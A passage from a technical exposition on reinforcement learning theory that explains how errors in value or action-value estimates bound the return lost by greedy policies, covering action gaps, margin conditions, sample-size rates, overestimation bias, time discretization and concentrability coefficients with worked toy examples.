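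The loss depends on the direction of the errors as well as their size. Even errors well above the threshold cause no loss if the best action still has the highest estimated value. In the grid task from the first section, V* is γ^d for a square d steps from the goal. If the agent uses −d as its estimate instead, the error at a square 50 steps away is about 50, although the true value there is almost 0 and no true value exceeds 1. The agent still takes a shortest path, because the neighbour nearest to the goal has the highest estimate.

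To choose the right action, the agent has to rank the actions correctly. In the three-state example, V̂ correctly ranks B above A and A above C. The agent would choose correctly in A if it compared only the states' values, but adding the reward for staying makes it choose wrongly. A correct ranking of the states is enough only when all the actions being compared earn the same immediate reward and each leads to one certain next state.

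### When close decisions are rare

A large MDP almost always has some states with tiny action gaps, so no realistic value error is below the threshold in every state. The average loss can still be small if the agent rarely visits those states. Farahmand turned this idea into a bound, using a method statisticians had developed for classification.

As shown in the previous section, the policy loss is a discounted sum of the return lost through individual choices. Averaged over the starting states, this sum equals 1/(1−γ) times the average return lost per choice over the states that the greedy policy visits. This average weights each state by the visitation distribution d, which gives the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state.

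Suppose a margin condition holds: for every t > 0, the agent spends at most a fraction c·t^ζ of that time in states with an action gap between 0 and t. With ζ = 0 and c = 1, this is always true. With ζ = 1, halving t halves the permitted fraction, and with a larger ζ the fraction falls by more than half. States in which all actions are equally good do not count, since no choice there can be wrong.

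For an agent with Q̂, the bound then takes three steps.

1. In a state with a gap above 2ε, the agent chooses an optimal action and the cost is zero.
2. In any other state the cost is at most 2ε, and it is zero if all actions are equally good.
3. States with a gap between 0 and 2ε take up at most c(2ε)^ζ of the time, so the average cost per step is at most 2ε · c(2ε)^ζ.

The expected loss is therefore at most

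c(2ε)^(1+ζ)/(1−γ)

Smaller errors reduce both the return lost per mistake and the number of states where a mistake is possible. With c = 1, ζ = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04, whereas the general bound is 2. If the agent acts greedily on V̂, γε replaces ε throughout.

The condition concerns the states that the greedy policy visits, which depend partly on the errors. In the two-state example, an agent stuck in A spends all its time in a state with a gap of exactly 2γε, so close decisions are not rare. Farahmand instead measures the gaps under the long-run distribution of the optimal policy, which does not depend on the errors. He then needs a concentrability coefficient to bound how much more often other policies visit any state. In the two-state example, the optimal policy settles in B and never returns to A, so the coefficient is infinite and his theorem rightly does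 not guarantee a smaller loss.

His experiment used a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. During value iteration, the largest error in the action values fell roughly as γ^k after k rounds, while the average loss fell roughly as γ^(1.85k). If both trends hold over 100 rounds, the error shrinks by a factor of about 170 and the loss by a factor of about 13,000. The bound would give an exponent of 1.85 for ζ = 0.85. This is only one example, but the measured gaps fit the explanation, since very few states in the chain had a gap near zero.

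Farahmand's theorem covers only two actions, and its gain depends on the error measure. With ζ = 1, the loss is of order ε² when ε is the largest error, and of order ε^(4/3) when ε is the root-mean-square error. There is no gain for the mean absolute error. The average error can be small even when the errors are large in the states where the decision is close.

A lemma in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) relaxes another part of the condition by requiring it only for small t. The loss is bounded, so a larger constant covers the larger errors.

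*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) extends the condition to the gaps in a learning agent's current estimate, since the agent acts on those and does not know the gaps in Q*. If the current action values are wrong by at most e, each estimated gap differs from the true one by at most 2e, so an estimated gap of t means a true gap of at most t + 2e. As long as e is at most k times the smallest t that matters, the condition holds for the estimated gaps with the same ζ and a constant (1+2k)^ζ times as large. This also assumes that the agent spends no time in states where two actions are equally good, because small errors turn such ties into small gaps, and those states then count as close decisions.

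### How much data a small loss requires

Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to any finite number of actions and related the loss to the amount of data. Their agent learns from n recorded transitions and cannot collect more. Standard analyses at the time showed the loss shrinking as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold would take a hundred times as much data.

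The margin condition has to hold for the visitation distribution of every policy that the method might produce. For each state and action, an error in Q̂ several times larger than some typical size aₙ must also be extremely unlikely, but no limit on the largest error is needed. Under these assumptions, the expected loss is of order aₙ^(1+ζ)/(1−γ).

The proof sorts the states into bands by action gap, with the gaps doubling from each band to the next. In each successive band, a wrong choice loses twice as much return, and the permitted share of time spent there grows by a factor of 2^ζ. But a wrong choice also requires an error twice as large, and the probability of such an error falls much faster than the loss and the permitted time grow. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from states with gaps of about aₙ or less.

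When aₙ shrinks as 1/√n, the loss shrinks as n^(−(1+ζ)/2). The exponent ζ depends on the problem, and Hu and colleagues derive it for two common settings.

If Q* is linear in features of the state, and no policy concentrates its visits too heavily in any region of the feature space, then ζ = 1. The difference between two actions' values is also linear, so the states where it is less than t form a strip whose width is proportional to t. The loss then shrinks as 1/n, so a tenfold reduction takes only ten times as much data. Hu and colleagues expect the same for most smooth, nonlinear problems, but they leave the proof to future work.

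With finitely many states, there is a smallest positive action gap. Once the typical error aₙ is less than half of this gap, the upper bound on the loss shrinks exponentially in n. But the smallest gap may be tiny. In the three-state example it is 0.08, so the exponential phase starts only when aₙ is below 0.04. In an MDP with millions of states, the exponential phase might never start with a realistic amount of data.

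Hu and colleagues also ran a simulation with states in a unit square, two actions and γ = 0.9. They used fitted Q-iteration, which works like the fitted Q-evaluation described earlier but estimates Q*. They varied the sample size n from 64 to 512 and repeated each setting 70 times. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell with a slope of −0.96, with a 75 percent confidence interval of ±0.08. The slope would be −1 if the loss shrank as 1/n and −0.5 if it shrank as 1/√n. The result clearly favours the 1/n rate for this problem, but it comes from one randomly drawn MDP and covers only an eightfold range of sample sizes.

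To prove the 1/n rate for this algorithm, Hu and colleagues assume that applying the Bellman operator to a function the agent can represent always gives another function it can represent, and that the data cover every direction in the feature space. Their analysis shows that a greedy policy can improve faster than the value estimates it is based on, but only if those estimates are accurate.

### Continuous actions

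Many decisions are quantities, such as an order size or a price. If Q* changes continuously with the action, actions close to the best one have values only slightly lower. The action gap is then zero in almost every state, and the results above no longer apply. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) replaces the gap with two measures of shape.

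The first assumption is that Q* drops by at least g·x^p at a distance x from the best action, where g may vary between states. For a smooth peak, p = 2 and g measures how sharp the peak is. The second assumption is that the error in Q̂ changes by at most Λ·x^q between two actions a distance x apart, with q between 0 and 1.

Suppose the greedy action is a distance x from the best one. The agent preferred it, so the change in the error must have made up for the drop in value:

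g·x^p ≤ Λ·x^q

For p = 2 and q = 1 this gives x ≤ Λ/g, and the loss from the choice is at most Λx ≤ Λ²/g. If Λ shrinks as 1/√n, the loss shrinks as 1/n. The agent's action is slightly wrong in almost every state, but a slightly wrong action loses very little return near the top of a smooth peak.

If the error can jump between neighbouring actions, so that q = 0, the loss shrinks only as 1/√n. For the loss to shrink faster, the error must vary smoothly as well as be small. A small error that tilts the peak slightly can be harmless, but an error of the same size can cause a large loss if it creates a false peak elsewhere.

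Some states may have very flat peaks, where g is close to zero. Wang and colleagues assume that states with g below t have a probability of at most a constant times t^(1/m), so a larger m allows more of them. They also assume that no policy visits any set of states much more often than a fixed reference distribution does. The expected loss then shrinks as n^(−r), where r is the smaller of

p/(2(p−q)) and (m+1)/(2m)

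with an additional factor of log n when the two are equal. With p = 2, q = 1 and m = 2, for example, flat peaks are the limiting factor and the loss shrinks as n^(−3/4). Whenever q is positive, the rate is faster than 1/√n.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, no learning method can do better across all problems that meet these assumptions. One of their constructions has two equally plausible peaks, and the sign of a small quantity θ decides which is higher. If the magnitude of θ is about 1/√n, no method can reliably determine its sign from n samples, so any method will often choose the wrong peak. A rate slower than 1/n can therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than a weakness of acting greedily.

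The smoothness condition holds in two of the operations examples, restocking several products and dividing service capacity among several queues. In both, the agent knows how the system works but has to learn the distribution of demand or of arriving work from data. Changing the action then only shifts that distribution by a small amount. If the distribution has a regular enough density, the error varies smoothly with the action and q is positive. But if demand comes in whole units, even a tiny shift can move a large amount of probability, and the condition may fail.

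An agent with continuous actions may also find only an approximate maximum of Q̂ or of the one-step score. *Upper bounds on policy loss* covers this case. If the chosen action's score under V̂ is within κ of the best, the upper bound on the loss rises by κ/(1−γ).

### Tasks that a good policy completes at almost no cost

The loss can also be small for a reason unrelated to action gaps. *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that minimise costs, with the total discounted cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In many tasks with a goal, only failure is costly and a good policy almost never fails, so the optimal expected cost v* is close to zero.

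When the optimal expected cost v* is small, estimates of it are less noisy. A random cost X between 0 and 1 satisfies X² ≤ X, so its variance is at most its mean. If the mean is v*, the average of n independent observations has a typical error of at most √(v*/n). When v* = 0.01, this bound is 0.1/√n, a fifth of the 0.5/√n that is possible when the mean is 0.5.

To benefit from this, the agent has to give the low-noise observations more weight when it fits Q̂. The usual squared loss penalizes an error of 0.1 equally everywhere, while the log-loss, which is standard for predicting probabilities, penalizes it more near 0 and 1. It penalizes a prediction of 0.1 when the true mean is 0 about five times as much as a prediction of 0.6 when the true mean is 0.5. The choice of loss matters only if a formula for Q̂ has to trade off errors in different states, because with a separate table entry for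 every state and action, both losses give the same estimates.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that fitted Q-iteration with log-loss, after k rounds, exceeds the optimal cost by at most

(1/(1−γ)²) · [ √(v*CN/n) + CN/((1−γ)²n) + γ^k ]

up to constant and logarithmic factors. C is a concentrability coefficient, which here limits how much more often any policy could encounter a state and action than the data contain it. N grows with the logarithm of the number of functions the agent can choose from. If v* is zero and k is large enough, only the middle term remains and the excess cost shrinks as 1/n. No margin condition is necessary.

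The proof requires independent samples, a finite C, and a set of candidate functions that contains Q* and is closed under the Bellman operator. The middle term also grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, n must exceed 100 million times CN before that term falls below 1, the highest possible cost. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining which tasks are easy than for predicting how many samples one of them will need.

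Ayoub and colleagues found that log-loss needed fewer samples than squared loss in experiments where the optimal policy reliably reached the goal. They also cite a single-decision example from Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021) in which an agent trained with squared loss cannot take advantage of a small v*. Both agents act greedily on their estimates, but the log-loss agent loses less return because its estimates are most accurate for actions that rarely fail.

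## How can an almost correct score give a badly wrong policy?

An agent is one step from a goal and has two actions. Going gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so Q*(go) = 1. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is. Waiting once and then going gives the same reward of 1 one step later, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, Q*(wait) = 0.99.

Suppose Q̂ is 0.005 too low for going and 0.005 too high for waiting. Both actions then score 0.995, and a greedy policy may wait. If it does, the agent is in the same state with the same scores on the next step, so it waits again. It never reaches the goal, and its return is 0 instead of 1. This loss equals the bound for Q̂, 2ε/(1−γ) = 2 × 0.005/0.01 = 1. With errors of 0.0051, waiting has the strictly higher score, so the agent waits no matter how the policy breaks ties.

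An agent that uses V̂ can make the same mistake even if V̂ is never too low. Going ends the episode, so it scores exactly 1 whatever V̂ is. Waiting scores 0.99 V̂, which reaches 1 when V̂ is 1.0101, so an overestimate of about one percent is enough to keep the agent waiting forever. The span-based bound is exact here too, since 0.99 × 0.0101/0.01 = 1.

### Accurate values and inaccurate comparisons

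Q*(wait) is high because it is the value of waiting once and then going, but the greedy agent never goes. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, point out that this is a general property of Q*. The value of a non-optimal action assumes that the agent will choose better if it returns to the same state, but a greedy policy that prefers the action once will prefer it every time. The true value of always waiting is 0. If the agent compared that value with 1, the errors would have to reach 0.5 before it chose wrongly.

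Bellemare and colleagues used this observation to modify the Bellman operator. When an action leads back to the same state, their operator evaluates it as if the agent will repeat the action instead of switching to the best one. In the example this gives Q(wait) = 0.99 Q(wait), whose only solution is 0. The action gap grows from 0.01 to 1, and going remains optimal. The correction applies only when a single action leaves the agent in the same state, so it doesn't cover an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring squares, even though this wastes just as much time.

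The example also shows why accuracy should not be measured as a percentage of the value. A value adds up rewards over many steps, while a choice between actions often depends on the effect of a single step. Baird observed in *Advantage Updating* (1993) that one wrong action in a long sequence of good ones usually has little effect on the total. Q* can therefore differ greatly between distant states but hardly at all between actions in the same state.

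In a corridor where the agent can start up to 100 steps from the goal and can step forward or wait, V* ranges from 1 next to the goal to 0.37 at the far end. An estimate Q̂ that assigns V*(s) to both actions in every state s is exact for stepping forward and at most 0.01 too high for waiting. It captures almost all of the variation in Q* but contains no information about which action to take.

### Errors that recur and errors that change

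The waiting agent is stuck because Q̂ is fixed, so it gives the same wrong comparison on every visit. If the errors changed at random from step to step, the agent would need only one favourable draw to reach the goal.

Let p be the probability of waiting at each step. The expected return is then (1−p)/(1−γp), and the loss is

p(1−γ)/(1−γp)

An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step loses only 0.0099, and even one that waits 90 percent of the time loses just 0.083.

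Suppose each action's error comes independently from a uniform distribution between −e and e. We can then compare an agent that draws the errors once and keeps them with one that draws new errors at every step.

| Largest possible error, e | Chance that waiting scores higher | Average loss, errors drawn once | Average loss, new errors at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 0.0014 |
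| 0.05 | 40.5% | 0.405 | 0.0068 |
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 0.490 | 0.0095 |

Errors of up to 0.5 that are redrawn at every step cause a smaller average loss than fixed errors of up to 0.01. Both actions have the same error distribution and going is truly better, so waiting gets the higher score less than half the time. The average loss from redrawn errors therefore stays below 0.01, however large the errors are.

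An agent that keeps learning may also stop waiting. After waiting once, a Q-learning agent moves its estimate for waiting from 0.995 towards a new target of 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.985. If it stores Q̂ in a table, even a small correction breaks the tie, and the agent goes. The mistake lasts only if learning has stopped, or if the agent's formula for Q̂ cannot lower this value without changing others.

A formula can also produce nearly the same error in many different states. Bellemare and colleagues trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal one kilometre away. The cyclist made a decision every hundredth of a second. They stored values on a grid with ten points for each of six quantities and interpolated between the points. One grid cell covers 36 degrees of the direction to the goal, but a step usually changes that direction by less than 0.18 degrees, so the cyclist can make 200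 or more decisions in a row using nearly the same interpolated errors. With the ordinary Bellman operator, the early greedy policies circled the goal forever, while the modified operator soon produced policies that reached it.

The policy can change abruptly even when Q̂ changes slowly. Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020), in *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*, tracked Q-learning for 500 steps in a two-state MDP. The agent acted greedily except for occasional random actions, and the true value of its policy jumped whenever the greedy action changed.

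They also trained a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which uses a neural network for Q̂, to land a simulated spacecraft. Its average return over 30 runs dipped at about the time the share of random actions reached its minimum. This may be because random actions had been helping the agent out of bad loops, but taking fewer of them also changes the data the agent learns from, which could also explain the dip.

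### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The waiting agent can still collect its reward if someone corrects Q̂ later, but in other tasks the damage is permanent. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. If the agent runs it carefully, it never breaks, so V* = 100 at γ = 0.99. If the agent runs it carelessly, the machine still earns 1 per step but has a 1 percent chance of breaking for good at each step. Running it carelessly for one step and carefully afterwards is worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 100 = 99.01.

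The action gap is 0.99, so errors of 0.5, again half a percent of the value, can reverse the choice. An agent that is always careless has an expected return of only 50.3, and its machine lasts 100 steps on average. Changing errors help much less here because the machine's operator has to keep choosing correctly, while the waiting agent needs to do so only once. If the agent chooses by coin toss at every step, its return is still only 66.9, a loss of a third.

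A single greedy choice based on Q̂ loses at most 2ε of return, as the proof of the bound showed. A step that destroys most of the return with certainty has a Q* far below that of the alternatives, so the greedy policy will not choose it if Q̂ is accurate to half a percent everywhere. One step can ruin the return only if Q̂ has a large error for some action in that state.

### Shorter time steps

Many agents control something that changes continuously, such as a robot arm, and their designers choose how often the agents act. Acting more often should allow finer control, but it also makes actions harder to compare.

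Suppose each step in the waiting example lasts one second and the discount depends on elapsed time. An agent that decides ten times a second has a discount factor of 0.99^0.1 per step, or about 0.999. Waiting one step delays its reward by only a tenth of a second.

| Step length | Effective horizon in steps | V* | Action gap | Error that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
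| 0.1 second | 995 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 second | 9,950 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The value of the state remains 1, but the accuracy that the agent needs increases about tenfold from each row to the next.

Baird described this effect in 1993, and Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved a general version. In a step of length Δt, the agent collects a reward proportional to Δt and the state moves by a distance proportional to Δt. If the value function is smooth, the value of the next state therefore differs from that of the current state by an amount of order Δt. So for every action

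Q(s,a) = V(s) + a term of order Δt

In continuous time, the part of Q that depends on the action vanishes. When Δt is small but positive, an approximation error much larger than Δt is likely to rank the actions in the wrong order. The theorem behind this result does not apply where the value function jumps. For example, a pendulum may be just on one side of the boundary between states where it can swing straight up and states where it must first build momentum. A brief action can then still make a large difference to the return.

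Baird's solution was to learn the differences between actions separately from the state's value. He defined the advantage of an action as

A*(s,a) = [Q*(s,a) − V*(s)]/Δt

In the waiting example, the advantage of waiting is about −0.01 per second at every step length. Dividing by Δt lets the agent fit the differences between actions on their own scale, so the much larger variation in V* does not obscure them. The division itself does not make an estimate more accurate, since an error of 0.005 in the advantage is the same as an error of 0.00005 in Q̂ when Δt = 0.01.

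He compared the two approaches on a problem in which the agent steers a number x towards zero and receives a penalty of x² + u² per unit of time, where u is the speed at which x changes. He counted the training steps until the average error in the policy fell below 0.001.

| Step length Δt | Q-learning | Advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
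| 0.0000003 | 34,678,545 | 216 |

Baird gave both methods formulas that could represent the exact solution, and he tuned Q-learning's step size more carefully than his own method's, so neither an inadequate formula nor poor tuning explains the slowdown. In Q*, the terms that involve the action are proportional to Δt, and Q-learning has to estimate these tiny terms precisely to find the best speed. However, the problem has only one state variable, so the factor of 160,000 in the last row is a poor guide to other tasks. In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Baird and Klopf found the same pattern in a problem with two opponents. Q-learning failed to converge as the time step became small, while advantage updating converged for any time step.

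Results with neural networks are less consistent. Tallec and colleagues compared a deep version of advantage updating with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks. They adjusted the discount factor to the step length so that shorter steps would not reduce how far ahead in time DDPG counted rewards. As the steps shrank, DDPG's performance still fell on two walking tasks and became more erratic on a pendulum. Advantage updating performed well on the pendulum and two walking tasks, but its results on a third walking task, Half-Cheetah, still seemed to depend on the step length. Results on the fifth task, balancing a pole on a cart, were too noisy to interpret.

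*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that Q-learning fails in the same way at high decision frequencies even when it predicts the full distribution of returns instead of the mean. As the time steps shrink, the differences between actions become smaller and errors can propagate through more decisions. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) studies conditions under which learning stays fast despite shorter steps.

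Bellemare and colleagues tested larger action gaps on 60 Atari video games, in which the agent usually chooses a new action every fifteenth of a second. They changed only DQN's learning rule, lowering each action's target by a fraction of the difference between the best action's current score and its own. The modified agent scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games and significantly lower on one. In a recorded episode of Space Invaders, its action gaps were much larger than DQN's. But its value estimates were also lower and more realistic, so the larger gaps may explain only part of the improvement.

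### Why the chosen action is often overrated

Estimates can become too high because the greedy policy always picks the highest score. Suppose n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Each error is zero on average, but the highest of them is not. The largest of n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n+1). Stretching this range to run from −ε to ε gives an average of

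−ε + 2ε · n/(n+1) = ε(n−1)/(n+1)

With two actions, the agent overestimates the value of its chosen action by a third of ε on average, and with ten actions by about 0.8ε. If the actions really are equally good, this error doesn't reduce the agent's return, but the return will be lower than the agent's estimate.

Errors lower the return when they make a slightly worse action look best. Suppose the waiting agent has several ways to waste a step, each worth 0.99, and all errors are uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. With one such action, there is a 12.5 percent chance that it scores higher than going. With four, the chance that at least one does is 31 percent, and with nine it is 40 percent. The errors are no larger, but each extra action is another chance for a bad option to look good. If the errors are fixed, an agent that picks a bad option repeats it forever.

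Thrun and Schwartz (1993) used the formula in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* to explain why Q-learning often failed when combined with neural networks. Q-learning moves Q̂(s,a) towards the reward plus γ times the highest score in the next state. On average, that score is too high by up to c = ε(n−1)/(n+1), so the target is too high by up to γc.

Suppose this happens at every step of a path to a goal worth 1. The last action has a value of 1, the one before it gets γ(1+c), and the calculation continues backwards in the same way. The scores should rise as the agent approaches the goal, but they do so only if γ(1+c) is below 1. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expect Q-learning to fail if

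γ > 1/(1+c)

Overestimation acts like a false bonus of c at every step. Collecting this bonus forever would have an estimated value of γc/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 exactly when γ is above the threshold. Never arriving then has a higher estimated value than arriving, as in the waiting example. With five actions, the limit on γ is 0.9375 when ε = 0.1, and using γ = 0.99 requires ε below about 0.015.

Lowering γ creates a different difficulty, because discounting also shrinks the differences between neighbouring states far from the goal. Thrun and Schwartz consider a path of L steps on which every value except the first is correct. For the scores to rise at the start of the path despite the overestimate, γ must satisfy

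γ^(L−1) − γ^L ≥ γc

With five actions and ε = 0.1, a path of five steps requires a discount factor γ between 0.52 and 0.91. A path of seven steps requires a γ between 0.82 and 0.85, and no γ works for eight steps. A path of 60 steps requires an ε below 0.0094, even with the best γ.

They tested these predictions on a simulated robot with five actions, which had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They tried values of γ from 0.1 to 0.98 and averaged eight runs for each. Learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, even with the most successful of their six approximation methods. With one of the weaker methods, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

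The experiment supports the claim that γ has an upper limit, but it does not test the formula for that limit, which would require measuring ε. The theory also assumes that errors are independent, and Thrun and Schwartz acknowledge that in practice they are usually related. An error shared by all actions in a state does not change which action is chosen, so the selection effect depends on how much the errors differ between actions, which can't be determined from ε alone.

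### Small losses and failed tasks

Because policy loss measures discounted return, a small loss does not always mean that the agent almost succeeded. Singh and Yee warn of this in the paper that presents their bound. If a task's only purpose is to reach a goal, strong enough discounting can make a policy that never reaches it score almost as well as an optimal one.

In the corridor, an agent 500 steps from the goal has an optimal value of 0.99^499, or about 0.0066, so it loses only 0.0066 if it never moves. To guarantee that it arrives, the bound on its loss must be below 0.0066, which requires ε below 0.000033. The loss is just as small if a single step at the start permanently closes the route to the goal. Q* for that step is only 0.0066 below the optimal value, so small errors can make the agent take it.

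Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which the agent ends up in the worst state with almost no measured loss. At each step it can eat cake for a reward of 1, with a 50 percent chance of moving permanently to a bad state, or abstain for a reward of 0. They set the value of the bad state so that eating once and then abstaining is slightly worse than always abstaining, say by 0.01. An error of 0.01 can then make the agent eat every time, which is the worst possible policy and certain to lead to the bad state. At γ = 0.99, however, the policy loss is only about 0.02, because the reward for eating almost offsets the low value of the bad state. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the rewards reflect what the designer cares about.

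Singh and Yee advise choosing rewards and discount factors so that small numerical errors do not prevent the agent from meeting the important goals. Thrun and Schwartz suggest replacing discounting with a fixed penalty per step. With a penalty of 1 per step in the corridor, waiting is always 1 worse than moving, whether the goal is 5 or 500 steps away. The values grow in magnitude with distance, so keeping the same absolute accuracy requires a smaller relative error, but the differences between actions no longer shrink.

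Singh and Yee saw their theorem mainly as good news, because it shows that small errors cannot cause arbitrarily bad performance when the discount factor is fixed. In the waiting example, an agent that keeps improving its estimate will eventually act correctly.

The guarantee is useful because its limit on the loss shrinks with ε. A finite limit alone would mean little, since every policy has a finite loss when rewards are bounded and discounted. The guarantee weakens whenever a designer shortens the time step but keeps the same discounting per second, because this moves γ closer to 1. Singh and Yee list a discount factor "not too close to 1.0" among the conditions for good performance.

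## Which states does the value function have to get right?

In the bound 2ε/(1−γ), ε is the error at the state where Q̂ is most wrong, but a method that fits Q̂ to recorded transitions usually minimises the average squared error over those transitions. A state that makes up a thousandth of the data contributes only a thousandth of its squared error to that average. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, points out that guarantees based on the largest error are therefore of limited use in practice. A small average error keeps the loss of return small only if the average gives enough weight to the states that affect the return.

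### The loss as an average over visits

The results on action gaps already relied on writing the policy loss as an average over the states that the greedy policy visits.

Suppose the agent starts in a state drawn from a distribution μ and then follows the greedy policy π̂. Its visitation distribution is

d(s) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and the factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected policy loss is then

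E_μ[V*(s) − V^π̂(s)] = (1/(1−γ)) · E_d[V*(s) − Q*(s,π̂(s))]

with E_μ the average over starting states and E_d the average over visited states. This is the performance difference identity, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*.

Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, prove a version for any two policies in a few lines of matrix algebra. Write value functions as vectors, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under π̂, and let r be the vector of rewards that π̂ collects. Then V^π̂ = (I − γP)⁻¹r, and subtracting V* gives

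V^π̂ − V* = (I − γP)⁻¹ (r + γPV* − V*)

In state s, the second bracket equals Q*(s,π̂(s)) − V*(s). The inverse matrix equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, which adds up the discounted visits to each state. Averaging it over the starting states therefore gives d/(1−γ).

The identity reproduces the losses in the three-state example, where γ = 0.9 and each decision to stay in A loses 0.08. An agent that starts in A spends all its time there and loses 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. An agent that starts in C spends 10 percent of its discounted time in C, where it chooses correctly, and 90 percent in A, so it loses 0.9 × 0.08/0.1 = 0.72. An agent that starts in B never visits A, so it loses nothing.

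### Which errors count

The identity contains Q*, which the agent does not know. To bring in the errors of Q̂, let e(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Q̂(s,a). This is positive when Q̂ underrates an action and negative when Q̂ overrates it. If π*(s) is an optimal action in s, then

V*(s) − Q*(s,π̂(s)) = e(s,π*(s)) − e(s,π̂(s)) + [Q̂(s,π*(s)) − Q̂(s,π̂(s))]

The bracket is never positive, because π̂ takes the action with the highest score. Dropping it gives

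E_μ[V* − V^π̂] ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · E_d[e(s,π*(s)) − e(s,π̂(s))]

Replacing both errors by their largest possible size, ε, gives the maximum-norm bound. But most errors never enter this average, because it includes only the states that the agent visits and, in each of them, only the best action and the chosen one. An error raises the bound if Q̂ is too low for the best action or too high for the chosen one, and an error in the opposite direction lowers it.

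The states that matter are not fixed, because the states the greedy policy visits depend on Q̂. A large error in a state is harmless only while the policy does not visit it. If a designer corrects Q̂ elsewhere, the new greedy policy may start visiting that state, possibly because Q̂ overestimates its value.

The estimated value of the best action matters even in states where the agent never takes it. An agent that learns only from its own greedy choices gets no data about that action, so it may underrate the action indefinitely.

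With V̂, the errors that matter are one step further ahead, because the score of an action is wrong by γ times the average error in the next state's value. In the three-state example, an agent stuck in A never visits B, yet underestimating B by 0.05 adds 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the bound, as much as overestimating A does.

### From the agent's visits to the data

A fitting method measures errors on its data, so the bound needs a link between the agent's visits and the data. Let ν(s) be the fraction of the data that comes from state s. The concentrability coefficient C is the smallest number for which

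d(s) ≤ C·ν(s) in every state s

If C = 10, the agent visits no state more than ten times as often as it appears in the data. C equals 1 only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the agent visits a state that never appears in the data.

Let m(s) be the largest error of Q̂ among the actions in s. The two errors in the bound add up to at most 2m(s), so

E_μ[V* − V^π̂] ≤ (2/(1−γ)) · E_d[m] ≤ (2C/(1−γ)) · E_ν[m]

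For squared errors the coefficient is smaller. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

(E_d[m])² ≤ E_d[m²] ≤ C · E_ν[m²]

Taking the square root shows that the loss is at most 2√C/(1−γ) times the root-mean-square error on the data.

A single rare state is enough to make these bounds hold with equality. Suppose V* is 0 everywhere, and one state accounts for 0.1 percent of the data. In that state the agent faces the choice from the earlier two-state example, with ε = 1. Leaving is worth 0 and staying is worth −2, but Q̂ assigns −1 to both. Q̂ is exact in all other states, so its average error on the data is 0.001.

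The two actions tie, so a greedy policy may stay in this state forever. If the agent starts there, d = 1 for that state and C = 1/0.001 = 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the agent loses 2 per step and 200 in total, which equals the bound of 2 × 1,000 × 0.001/0.01.

The root-mean-square error is √0.001, or about 0.032, and √C is about 32, so their product is again 1. The square root helps only when the errors are spread out, as when Q̂ is wrong by 0.001 in every state.

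| Pattern of errors | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Largest error | Bound from C | Bound from √C | Bound from ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the rare state, 0 elsewhere | 0.001 | 0.032 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.001 in every state | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 200 | 6.3 | 0.2 |

The mean absolute error cannot distinguish the two patterns, although the possible losses differ by a factor of 1,000.

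Competent behaviour naturally produces data sets like this. Suppose the agent normally works elsewhere and slips into the bad state with probability 0.001 at each step. An operator who nearly always leaves at once spends about 0.1 percent of the time there, so the state makes up about 0.1 percent of the recordings. A greedy policy that stays in the bad state never leaves it. Starting from elsewhere, this policy spends about 9 percent of its discounted time there, 90 times the share in the data, and loses about 18 units of return.

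Counting states is enough only if the data also cover the actions. If the operator never stayed, the recordings would contain the bad state but give no information about the value of staying there. The coefficient then has to compare state-action pairs, including those for both the chosen action and the best one.

### Weights for grouped states

The choice of weights also matters when the agent knows all rewards and transition probabilities and the only limitation is the form V̂ can take. Van Roy (2005), in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, studied this for state aggregation, which groups the states and gives every state in a group the same value. Approximate value iteration then alternates between applying the operator T and replacing the new values in each group with their weighted average. Averaging cannot increase the maximum-norm distance between two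 functions, so for fixed weights the combined step is still a contraction, and the iteration converges to a single V̂.

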